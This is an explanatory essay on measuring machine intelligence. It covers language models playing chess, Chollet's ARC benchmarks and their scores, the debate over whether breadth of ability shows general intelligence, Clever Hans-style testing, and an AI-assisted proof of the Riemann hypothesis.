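A language model can learn about chess from written records, which list the moves but don't show the board. It could learn which moves often follow others without keeping track of where the pieces are. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this possibility with Othello, a simpler board game. They trained a network to predict moves from lists of earlier moves, and found that a probe could read the state of the board from the network's internal numbers. When they changed those numbers to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed to match. This result goes further than the probes of AlphaZero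 because it shows the network was using its record of the board. Adam Karvonen later found similar results for a network trained on chess games.

A program may keep track of the board without knowing the rules well enough to apply them to an altered game. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked language models whether short sequences of opening moves were legal, first in ordinary chess and then in a version where knights and bishops swapped starting squares. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, did much worse on the altered version. Someone who knew how the pieces moved could have answered both kinds of question by working through the moves, so GPT-4 was probably relying partly on familiar openings.

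Some early language models could play chess quite well without any visible reasoning. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* mentions an estimated rating of about 1700 for a version of GPT-3.5 that predicted the next move. It also describes a network that reached 2895 without any search, though DeepMind built it only for chess.

Newer language models can reason in words before they move. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, tested several of them in October 2026 against eight chess programs of different strengths. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a rating of 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 on the scale of the chess website Lichess, where the median grandmaster has 2730. Both companies have since released newer models, so the best language models may now be stronger.

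A rating of 2201 is far below AlphaZero's level, but it may be better evidence of broad ability, because the same model can also write a program or summarise a contract, and its developers didn't build it around chess. However, its training text must have included a great deal about chess, so the rating doesn't show how well the model could learn an unfamiliar game.

### Queen and the engine inside it

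Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton University also built their own model, Queen. It plays at a rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster, and explains its moves in English. It has about 4 billion parameters, which they estimate is roughly a thousandth of the number in the largest models.

Queen connects a network from Leela Chess Zero, which processes the chess position, to SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model with little or no special training in chess. The connections, called a bridge, let the language model use the Leela network's internal numbers as it generates text.

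The researchers first trained only the bridge, using questions such as which pieces stood on a certain row, which captures were possible, and what the board would look like after several moves. By the end, Queen correctly answered 96 per cent of even the hardest questions, which were about pieces and moves in future positions. They then trained Queen on about 8,400 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, which brought its rating to 1782.

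Seven rounds of further training raised the rating to 2697. In each round, Queen picked three promising moves in a position and analysed what might follow each. Another language model combined the three analyses into one explanation of the original position. Stockfish helped filter out mistakes, and Queen trained on the explanations that remained. This resembles AlphaZero's training, in which the network learns to predict what its search will find, except that Queen learns from explanations in words.

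The final rating is based on only 32 games. A rough calculation from the opponents' ratings suggests that chance alone could easily make it 100 points too high or too low. Even with an error that large, Queen would very probably remain well ahead of Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Which part can play chess?

The researchers also tested versions with a part or a stage of training missing:

| System | Rating |
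|---|---|
| Leela network alone | 2987 |
| Queen after all its training | 2697 |
| Queen after the first explanations | 1782 |
| Same stage, without the Leela network | 514 |
| Same stage, without training the bridge | 514 |

News coverage focused on the 514 rating. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) calculates that removing the engine lowered Queen's rating by 2,183 points, from 2697 to 514. But those ratings come from different stages of training. Queen was rated 1782 at the stage when the researchers removed the Leela network, so the measured drop was 1,268 points. Nobody reported what would happen if the language model went through all seven later rounds without Leela.

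The language model's rating of 514 also seems to be the lowest the test could give, since another chess-trained model that lost all 32 of its games got exactly the same rating. It therefore doesn't measure how badly the language model plays. Puzzle results show differences that don't appear in the ratings. The version without Leela avoided a serious mistake on its first move in 9.7 per cent of puzzles, compared with 1.3 per cent for the version whose bridge had no training and 73.9 per cent for the complete version at that stage.

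Queen needs both the Leela network and a trained bridge, but the two don't contribute equally to its chess. The Leela network plays better without the language model, which can hardly play at all without Leela. Queen is a little like a grandmaster who speaks only through an interpreter. As the interpreter improves, the advice we hear gets better, even if the grandmaster learns nothing new and the interpreter never becomes a strong player.

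Bhaskar and colleagues argue that Queen does more than repeat Leela's choices. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, Queen chose a different move from Leela 53.8 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence, because an imperfect copy would also often differ when several moves are almost equally good. Queen's 915-point rating gain is better evidence. It came during the seven rounds in which the researchers trained the language model and the bridge, so those parts must have learned something, though perhaps mostly how to use information already in Leela.

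Queen's explanations also suggest that its language model has a weak grasp of chess. GPT-5.6 Sol rated their use of chess ideas 2.76 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for its own explanations. Its ratings may be biased towards its own explanations, but some of Queen's mistakes are clear. One sample explanation describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, although Black's knights start on b8 and g8. The move that explanation recommends may still be good.

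The ability to find strong moves therefore comes mostly from the Leela network, though describing them in English takes the whole system. We could test whether the language model has learned to reason about chess by changing how the knight moves and explaining the new rule in words. The Leela network can't process the explanation, so its output would still reflect the old rule and would mislead the language model. Queen would have to determine, without being told, when to ignore that output.

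## A puzzle test built to measure learning instead of skill

Deep Blue's chess knowledge came largely from grandmasters, and AlphaZero's came from millions of practice games. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argues that developers can use either method to give a machine skill at a task they know in advance. If they can supply unlimited knowledge or practice, a high score reflects how much they supplied, not how well the machine would cope with anything new.

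Chollet's extreme case is a program that stores an action for every situation it has met. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar stored one. With enough practice data it could play any video game well, though it is hardly more than a lookup table. A real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find reliable ways to win.

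People aren't born knowing chess and can't practise it for 45,000 years, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it fairly efficiently. Their skill is therefore some evidence of their general ability. Chollet thinks people who complain about the AI effect overlook this. Engineers use general intelligence to write a chess program, but he considers the program no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof. This goes too far, as does Bruiger's similar claim, because a chess program can beat the people who wrote it.

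### Two learners with the same score

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The scope is the range of tasks we care about. To judge efficiency, we also need to know the system's priors (what it knows about a task before starting), its experience (the useful information it gets from practice) and the generalisation difficulty (how far the final test goes beyond what the practice covered). Without some averaging and weighting, the formula for one task amounts to

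skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose Ana and Ben enter a tournament for a card game, and each wins 60 per cent of their games. Ana has practised only ten times, and the tournament puts her in many situations she has never seen. Ben had a coach who taught him half the strategy, and then practised until he had seen nearly everything that could come up. We can put each quantity on a scale from 0 to 1:

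| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Experience | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Ana: 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1.0

Ben: 0.6 × 0.1 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.06

Ana and Ben rank equally in the tournament, but Ana's score on Chollet's measure is about 17 times Ben's. This doesn't prove that Ben is a slow learner, because he might have done just as well with ten practice games. To find out, we would have to give both the same preparation for several new games.

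The definition also helps decide whether to judge AlphaZero's training method or the network it produces. For Chollet, the training method is the intelligent system, and the finished network is only a "skill program", a fixed record of what the method has learned about one game.

Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet measures information by the length of computer programs, so nobody can calculate the amounts exactly. But he rejects ranking all agents on one absolute scale. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but would die on the surface of Venus. Human minds have similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. Chollet therefore limits his measure to tasks that people can do. This is a choice of weights, but he makes it openly and doesn't claim that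 his definition is the only correct one. His test measures a human-like kind of intelligence, so an octopus's failure on it would tell us little about the octopus's intelligence.

### What an ARC puzzle looks like

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), tries to give everyone the same preparation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids with up to 30 rows and columns, coloured in up to ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented puzzle in the same style, in which G is green, Y is yellow and a dot is black:

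```
Example 1

G G G G         G G G G
G . . G    →    G Y Y G
G G G G         G G G G

Example 2

G G G . G . G         G G G . G . G
G . G . G . G    →    G Y G . G . G
G G G . G G G         G G G . G G G

Test

G G G G . . . .
G . . G . G G .         ?
G . . G . G . .
G G G G . G G .
```

The first example suggests that the rule could be to turn every black square yellow. The second example rules this out, because the black squares inside the open shape on the right stay black. A better rule is to fill any space that green completely surrounds with yellow. In the test, the four black squares inside the closed shape turn yellow, and everything else stays the same.

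Solving this puzzle requires seeing a group of squares as one object and telling its inside from its outside. Chollet wanted the puzzles to need only "core knowledge", the basic assumptions people seem to be born with. These cover objects, simple geometry, small numbers, and the idea that some things act with a purpose. The puzzles don't use words or learned symbols such as arrows. Psychologists haven't settled exactly what people know at birth, so test takers are only roughly equally prepared.

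Official scores come from puzzles hidden from both the programs and their developers, because an engineer who knows the type of question can solve it and write the solution into a program. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote the program ANALOGY, which solved geometric puzzles from intelligence tests, and Chollet credits Evans with the thinking.

Brute force could still solve some of the hidden puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of them by trying combinations of handwritten operations, much as Deep Blue tried moves.

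### From 3 to 95.8 per cent

Chollet and Mike Knoop later set up the ARC Prize Foundation to run larger contests. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent that year. No one won the main prize, which the report called "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". Soon after the contest, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model did very well on the same type of puzzle.

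In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, a harder version with puzzles that combine several rules. People spend about 300 seconds on each puzzle on average, compared with about 30 in the original set. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that o3 scored only 3 per cent on the new puzzles that May. By December the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize had also verified a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 54 per cent at $30 per puzzle, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

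ARC Prize's *Results* give ARC-AGI-2 scores of 95.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and 93.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best models therefore went from failing nearly all the puzzles to solving nearly all of them in 18 months.

### Games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press a few keys, click on a square or undo a move. There are no instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help.

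The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a typical successful person:

level score = (person's actions / AI's actions)²

If the person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI gets 25 per cent. If the AI needs 100, it gets 1 per cent. This score is closer to Chollet's definition than a count of solved puzzles would be, because each action is a piece of experience with a new task.

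Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two finished every level. So the foundation's statement that people can solve 100 per cent of the games doesn't mean that everyone can.

When the test came out, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. Later scores depend heavily on the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* separates a standard setup from adapted ones. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setups also preserve its reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

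| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 79 per cent for Fable 5.2 comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on the foundation's December results, gives Fable 5.2 a score of 81.2 per cent and is the source for GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3 per cent.

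Mixing up the two setups makes progress look even faster than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. On the standard setup, scores rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

### How much did the setup help?

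OpenAI had complained about the standard setup before Astra came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company says it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly, since the model had solved open problems in mathematics. The model's score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. Astra later scored 96.7 per cent on the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored on the standard setup at maximum effort.

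This help differs from the help grandmasters gave Deep Blue because neither setting contains any information about the games. The standard setup is like making a chess player forget everything after each move except what they wrote on a notepad. Human players didn't have that handicap, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because it treats all companies' models alike, and because the organization thinks a future AGI should be able to win that way too.

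A setup can also contain its designers' own strategies. *ARC-AGI-3* describes researchers who built software setups around three of the public games. With one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The researchers had supplied some of the skill themselves, and it didn't carry over to every game. The foundation keeps results like these off its official leaderboard.

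The choice of setup can also change which model scores higher. Fable beats GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup, but Astra is slightly ahead when each model uses an adapted setup. This is a practical example of Bennett's argument that a score belongs to a whole system and not to a program alone.

### Practice inside the game and before it

GPT-6 Astra did very well on the part of Chollet's definition that ARC-AGI-3 measures directly. On the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games, and it acknowledges that this was wrong. Astra's notes suggest that it did this by recording the rules of each game in a compact code of its own and using the code to plan several moves ahead.

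Astra's score of 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, though, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost because the foundation thinks intelligence includes solving problems efficiently, but Chollet's definition has no term for money or computing. Heavy computing is also less reason to doubt a result here than in chess. Deep Blue was programmed with the rules, so it could try out billions of moves without playing them. In ARC-AGI-3, a player can discover the rules only by making moves that count against the score.

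Practice before the test is a bigger problem. Chollet's formula divides by all of a system's relevant priors and experience, and a language model may have trained on many similar puzzles. Developers can have a model invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with the first two versions of ARC, deliberately or not. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's own color codes, 3 for green and 6 for magenta, though the foundation's prompt hadn't mentioned the codes or named the test.

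This shows that Gemini had seen ARC data, but not how much of its score came from that. To make such practice less useful, ARC-AGI-3's designers published only 25 easier games and made the hidden ones different. A company could still build thousands of imitation games, and ARC Prize can't inspect its training data. The human players had relevant experience too, since many had probably played video games and would expect to find levels and goals.

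The ARC-AGI-2 contest shows how far special preparation can go. Its entries run without internet access on limited hardware. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the first ARC Grand Prize. The previous year's winning score was 24 per cent. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes another leading system, which scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. That system started from a general language model, but Frieder attributes its result to many separate design and training choices, so the scores partly reflect the engineering.

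Much narrower programs can also solve some of the puzzles. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network. It has some core knowledge built in and searches for short rules that fit the examples. The program solved 13.33 per cent of a public set for less than a hundredth of a cent per puzzle.

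A good score on ARC-AGI-2 alone is therefore weak evidence of broad intelligence, for much the same reason as a win at chess. It doesn't reliably predict success on the next version of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8 per cent on the games in the next version.

Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is much stronger evidence of intelligence than Deep Blue's victory. The games were hidden, so neither Astra nor OpenAI's engineers could have memorised the solutions, and Astra learned each game's rules in fewer actions than people needed. But nobody can calculate its intelligence with Chollet's formula, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much relevant practice it had beforehand. If it had practised on thousands of similar games, it would be more like Ben than Ana.

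### Replacing each test that a machine passes

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further and said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither defined AGI or named a test that would settle whether it had arrived.

ARC Prize defines an AGI as a system that could learn any skill a person can, and as efficiently. In its spring 2026 paper, the foundation argued that AI models fell short of this partly because they reasoned well only in areas where they already had plenty of knowledge. In September, in a post that Chollet reviewed, the foundation called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what models can do, but added that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It explained that the games are small and have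 fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether machines can come up with new ideas.

A critic could therefore object that the foundation's position is unfalsifiable. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between machines and people as "definitionally a moving target". Someone who replaces every test a machine passes can keep denying that AGI exists, whatever machines do.

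ARC Prize's defence is that each version has to test what the last one left open. This is reasonable, because a test can't distinguish between models that all score nearly 100 per cent. The foundation also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't invent this excuse after Astra's success. Some of its predictions were also testable and turned out to be wrong, such as the prediction that people would continue to need fewer actions than models.

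This justifies making new tests but leaves open what would persuade the foundation that AGI had arrived. The best answer comes from its design rule, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states as "easy for humans, hard for AI" for every version. If designers tried seriously and could no longer find any such tasks, that would be strong evidence that the gap between humans and AI had closed. The foundation's position is falsifiable in this sense, as long as "easy for humans" keeps the same meaning.

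The meaning of a machine's failure may already be changing. An original ARC puzzle took people about half a minute, while a game could qualify for ARC-AGI-3 even if eight of the ten people who tried it failed to finish. A test of invention could be harder still, since most people rarely come up with an idea that is new to everyone. If ordinary people can't pass ARC-AGI-4, a machine's failure won't show that it lacks something they have.

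## Language models, mathematical proofs and the argument from breadth

Chess, Go and the ARC puzzles each test one kind of task, so critics can say that a machine has mastered only that kind. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) avoids this objection by arguing that the best language models are already generally intelligent because they do well at so many different kinds of task.

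Proponents of the argument from breadth start from a common definition, in which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They treat intelligence as a functional property, so they don't count a computer's lack of neurons against it. Instead of relying on a single test, they look for breadth, meaning ability in several fields such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning doing these things well. A pocket calculator, for example, is very good at arithmetic but has no breadth.

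They also reject the common demands that a machine know everything or be able to do every task, since no person meets them. An octopus can control eight arms independently, and nobody thinks people are less intelligent because they can't.

Writing for the University of California, Johnson describes the argument's three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second is expert work, such as winning a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad or solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery of a kind very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues thought language models had reached the first two levels. In a March 2025 experiment, for example, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the real people.

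Proponents of the argument from breadth hold that no single test settles whether a system is intelligent, but that evidence accumulates. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. If a stranger can discuss physics, find the flaw in a lease and write a decent sonnet, general ability explains this better than a series of lucky guesses.

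### When evidence adds up

The argument depends on whether the successes could share a cause other than intelligence. Suppose a model passes ten exams in ten subjects, and each time there is a 50 per cent chance that it passed only because it had seen the questions. If those chances are independent, the probability that it passed all ten for that reason is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. But if the model's training text included either all ten papers or none of them, the probability is still 1 in 2, and the last nine passes add no evidence about whether it had seen the questions.

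When a stranger does well in exams on ten subjects, we rarely worry about memorisation, because nobody has memorised the papers for all ten. A language model has trained on much of the internet, so success on many familiar tests is weaker evidence of intelligence than it would be for a person. Breadth is the strongest evidence when the tasks are new, or when a trick that works on one would be useless on the others.

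### Parrots, bodies and the Oracle of Delphi

Chen and colleagues answer several standard objections. One is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding them. Johnson points out that if this objection were right, the models should fail at truly new problems. Chen and colleagues think the models already do too well on such problems for the objection to hold. But Bergen, one of Chen's three co-authors, admits that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities arose.

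Another objection is that intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues reply that we would call an alien intelligent if it talked to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent. Hawking is a poor example, because he had learned about the world with a healthy body before his illness. The alien is a better one. But Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, noticed a problem with the whole reply. Their definition covers almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do, and some of those involve moving around. Chen and colleagues can't use human abilities as their standard and then accuse critics of bias for doing the same. They could solve this by limiting their claim to tasks that people can do at a keyboard.

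They also accept that language models don't set their own goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers, but only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter, suggests that general intelligence might require forming new goals when the situation changes. The oracle example shows that something could be intelligent without starting a conversation. But long projects go wrong in ways nobody foresaw, and whoever is doing them has to decide what to do next. A model that can't do this will fail at such projects, so we can test for the ability by assigning them to models.

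Chen and colleagues' view of learning is almost the opposite of François Chollet's. They say that someone who took ten years to master chess plays just as well as someone who took one. This is true of their chess, but if both players took up Go, most of us would expect the faster learner to do better.

### Similar behaviour, different causes

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to Chen and colleagues in *Nature* and published a longer version online. They argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and colleagues confuse success on benchmarks with general intelligence. Companies can train models on the benchmarks or on similar material, and even without such training, very different processes can produce the same behaviour.

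One of their examples is a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they hadn't seen before. This doesn't show that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. In a more recent example, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, while the models still gave confident answers.

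These examples show that a narrow test can mislead us, but not that behaviour is a bad guide in general. Researchers found the difference between people and models by looking at more of their behaviour, namely how confident each was when the evidence was poor. We doubt that pigeons reason as we do mainly because they fail at so many other tasks.

The reply also appeals to Legg and Hutter's definition as the original standard for general intelligence. But their formula scores an agent only by its results, so an unfamiliar process matters only if it leads to failure in some environment. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think it does. They say language models struggle with long chains of reasoning, break down when conditions change slightly, and depend on people to set up their tasks and correct their mistakes. These are claims about performance, so new results can overturn them.

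The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better argument about causes in the comments at Daily Nous. In a grocery shop, he can tell with a quick look that a piece of fruit is real. If he learned that many people had been making convincing imitations, a quick look would no longer be enough. He thinks we should likewise take into account that engineers built language models to produce humanlike text. Behaviour that is good evidence of intelligence in a person, or even in an alien that evolved, may be poor evidence in a computer.

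Maudlin is right that the same behaviour can deserve different interpretations. But he also says that no performance, however good, could convince him by itself, because a huge lookup table could produce it. We know that a language model is far too small to be such a table, so we never have to rely on performance by itself. We can also investigate further, just as someone who suspects that an apple is fake can cut it open or plant its seeds. Maudlin's argument is a reason to use harder tests on machines than on people.

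### Gold and pyrite

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, published in Catholic World Report, the philosopher Edward Feser objects to the whole approach. He separates the question of what intelligence is from the question of how we can detect it, and thinks Chen and colleagues answer neither. He argues that their definition is circular because it relies on "cognitive" tasks, which usually means tasks that need intelligence. He also considers it too broad, like a definition of gold as a yellowish metal, which couldn't be used to prove that a nugget was gold and not pyrite. Feser himself defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

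What intelligence is and how to measure it are different questions, but people can make progress on the second before answering the first, as the history of thermometers shows. Miners could tell gold from pyrite without knowing about atoms, because gold flattens under a hammer and pyrite shatters. It would help to have a similar test for intelligence, a task at which real intelligence succeeds and an imitation fails.

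Feser doesn't offer a test because he thinks we already know that computers can only simulate intelligence, just as Penn and Teller's methods can only simulate magic, however good the show. But a valid proof found by a computer is a real proof, just as a correct sum done by a computer is a real sum. The proof also moves logically from one proposition to another, as Feser's definition requires. He would reply, like Searle, that the computer doesn't grasp what its symbols mean, and no test score could settle whether it does.

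*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the *Nature* article, makes a milder criticism. It calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the article's question is yes in one sense and no in another. This seems right, and it means we have to look at particular abilities and how they fit together.

### Clever Hans

The best-known warning about such tests comes from Clever Hans, a horse in Germany who, in the early 1900s, seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and identify composers. He answered by tapping a hoof. People suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but he could still answer when the trainer was away, and an official investigation in 1904 decided that his abilities were genuine.

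The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions and found that Hans couldn't answer if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching for tiny changes of expression that told him when to stop tapping. The questioners didn't know they were making them, and Hans could read Pfungst's face even when Pfungst tried to keep it blank. Nobody had cheated, but Hans had given the right answers without being able to do arithmetic.

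The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks AI researchers should test machines the way Pfungst tested Hans. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she sets out six principles from research on animals and babies, whose minds are also hard for adults to interpret. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris and Cheke (2025) make a similar proposal and note that psychologists have already extended words like "cognition" to bees, ants and octopuses.

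Mitchell's first principle is to remember that we tend to see human qualities everywhere. A monkey that seems to be smiling happily is terrified. The second principle is to look for other explanations and design experiments to rule them out. In 2007, for example, researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. Sceptics noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top after being helped. When they put the bounce in the other scene instead, the babies' preference changed. The argument continued until 2024, when a study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

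This example also answers Chen and colleagues' complaint that critics hold machines to a stricter standard than people. Psychologists are just as strict with babies. We trust ordinary adults more readily because we already know a lot about what adults can do.

The third principle is to vary the questions. GPT-3 did about as well as people, or better, on several sets of problems such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *pqrs* change to?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis then reordered the alphabet or replaced the letters with other symbols. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and some later GPT models did much worse. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a study of 11 language models in which even reordering the multiple-choice answers could affect performance.

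The fourth is to be curious about how a system gets its answers. Mitchell's group gave people and several models, including OpenAI's o3, some simple ARC-style puzzles and asked them to explain the rule. When the answer grid was right, people stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time and the models about 70 per cent. In the other cases, the models had found a different rule that happened to work, or gave one that didn't fit the examples.

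All of these models are now old, and newer ones may do much better on the same tests.

### A proof that nobody could have memorised

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject.

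The Riemann Hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are spread out. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a simple version that treats each whole number x above 1 as having a probability of 1/ln x of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these probabilities for every number up to a million gives a prediction of about 78,627 primes. The actual count is 78,498, so the prediction is off by 129. According to the hypothesis, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to. For a million, that square root is 1,000.

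The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes independent checks at the University of Waterloo, which confirmed that the formal statements match the intended theorems and that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second checking program, written separately by other people, also accepted the proof.

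This result passes the test that Clever Hans failed. Nobody knew the answer, so Claude can't have picked it up from the person asking, and it can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist. The problem also wasn't chosen afterwards to make AI look good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, on why this matters. A sceptic could ask whether the famous problems AI solved earlier just happened to be easy for machines, but people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis in advance for decades as the problem to watch.

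Most people also expected it to take much longer. A week before the announcement, forecasters were still predicting 2035. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in October the mathematician Terence Tao said the problem was beyond current AI and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

### Claude's part and Alpöge's

Claude had help with the proof. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and found the corresponding situation in the real problem. Then, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Among other things, Claude worked out how long a crucial chain of steps had to be. Alpöge admits he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the final argument. The work also drew on other people's results. His timeline starts on 6 October with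 a discovery announced by OpenAI and ends with the proof on 16 November.

Alpöge chose the problem and the general strategy, and Claude seems to have supplied much of the difficult mathematics that made the strategy work. The evidence for this is mostly Alpöge's own account, and his employer sells Claude. But he also had reasons to claim more credit for himself, which makes the credit he gives Claude more believable.

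Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that if artificial general intelligence had arrived, Claude wouldn't have needed a mathematician to guide it. This sets the standard too high. Andrew Wiles needed Richard Taylor's help to repair his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody concluded that Wiles lacked general intelligence. But Marcus is right that the proof can't show how well Claude would choose a problem or a strategy by itself. A comparison like Pfungst's would tell us more. We could give a similar problem to Claude alone, to a less talented mathematician working with Claude, and to Alpöge working with a weaker model.

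### Is it Deep Blue again?

Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory, which he calls an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else. Zador also compares the two, arguing that every theorem already follows from the axioms, so finding a proof means searching a huge tree of possible arguments, much as Deep Blue searched possible moves.

The trees are very different to search, however. Deep Blue could list every legal move and had a scoring function that grandmasters had helped to write. A mathematician can try to prove any of an endless number of intermediate results, and nobody has a formula for how promising each one is. If a proof needs 1,000 steps, with ten sensible options at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible paths. Any system that finds a proof among them must be very good at deciding which paths are worth exploring, which is the ability that AI researchers in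 the 1950s hoped a chess champion would need.

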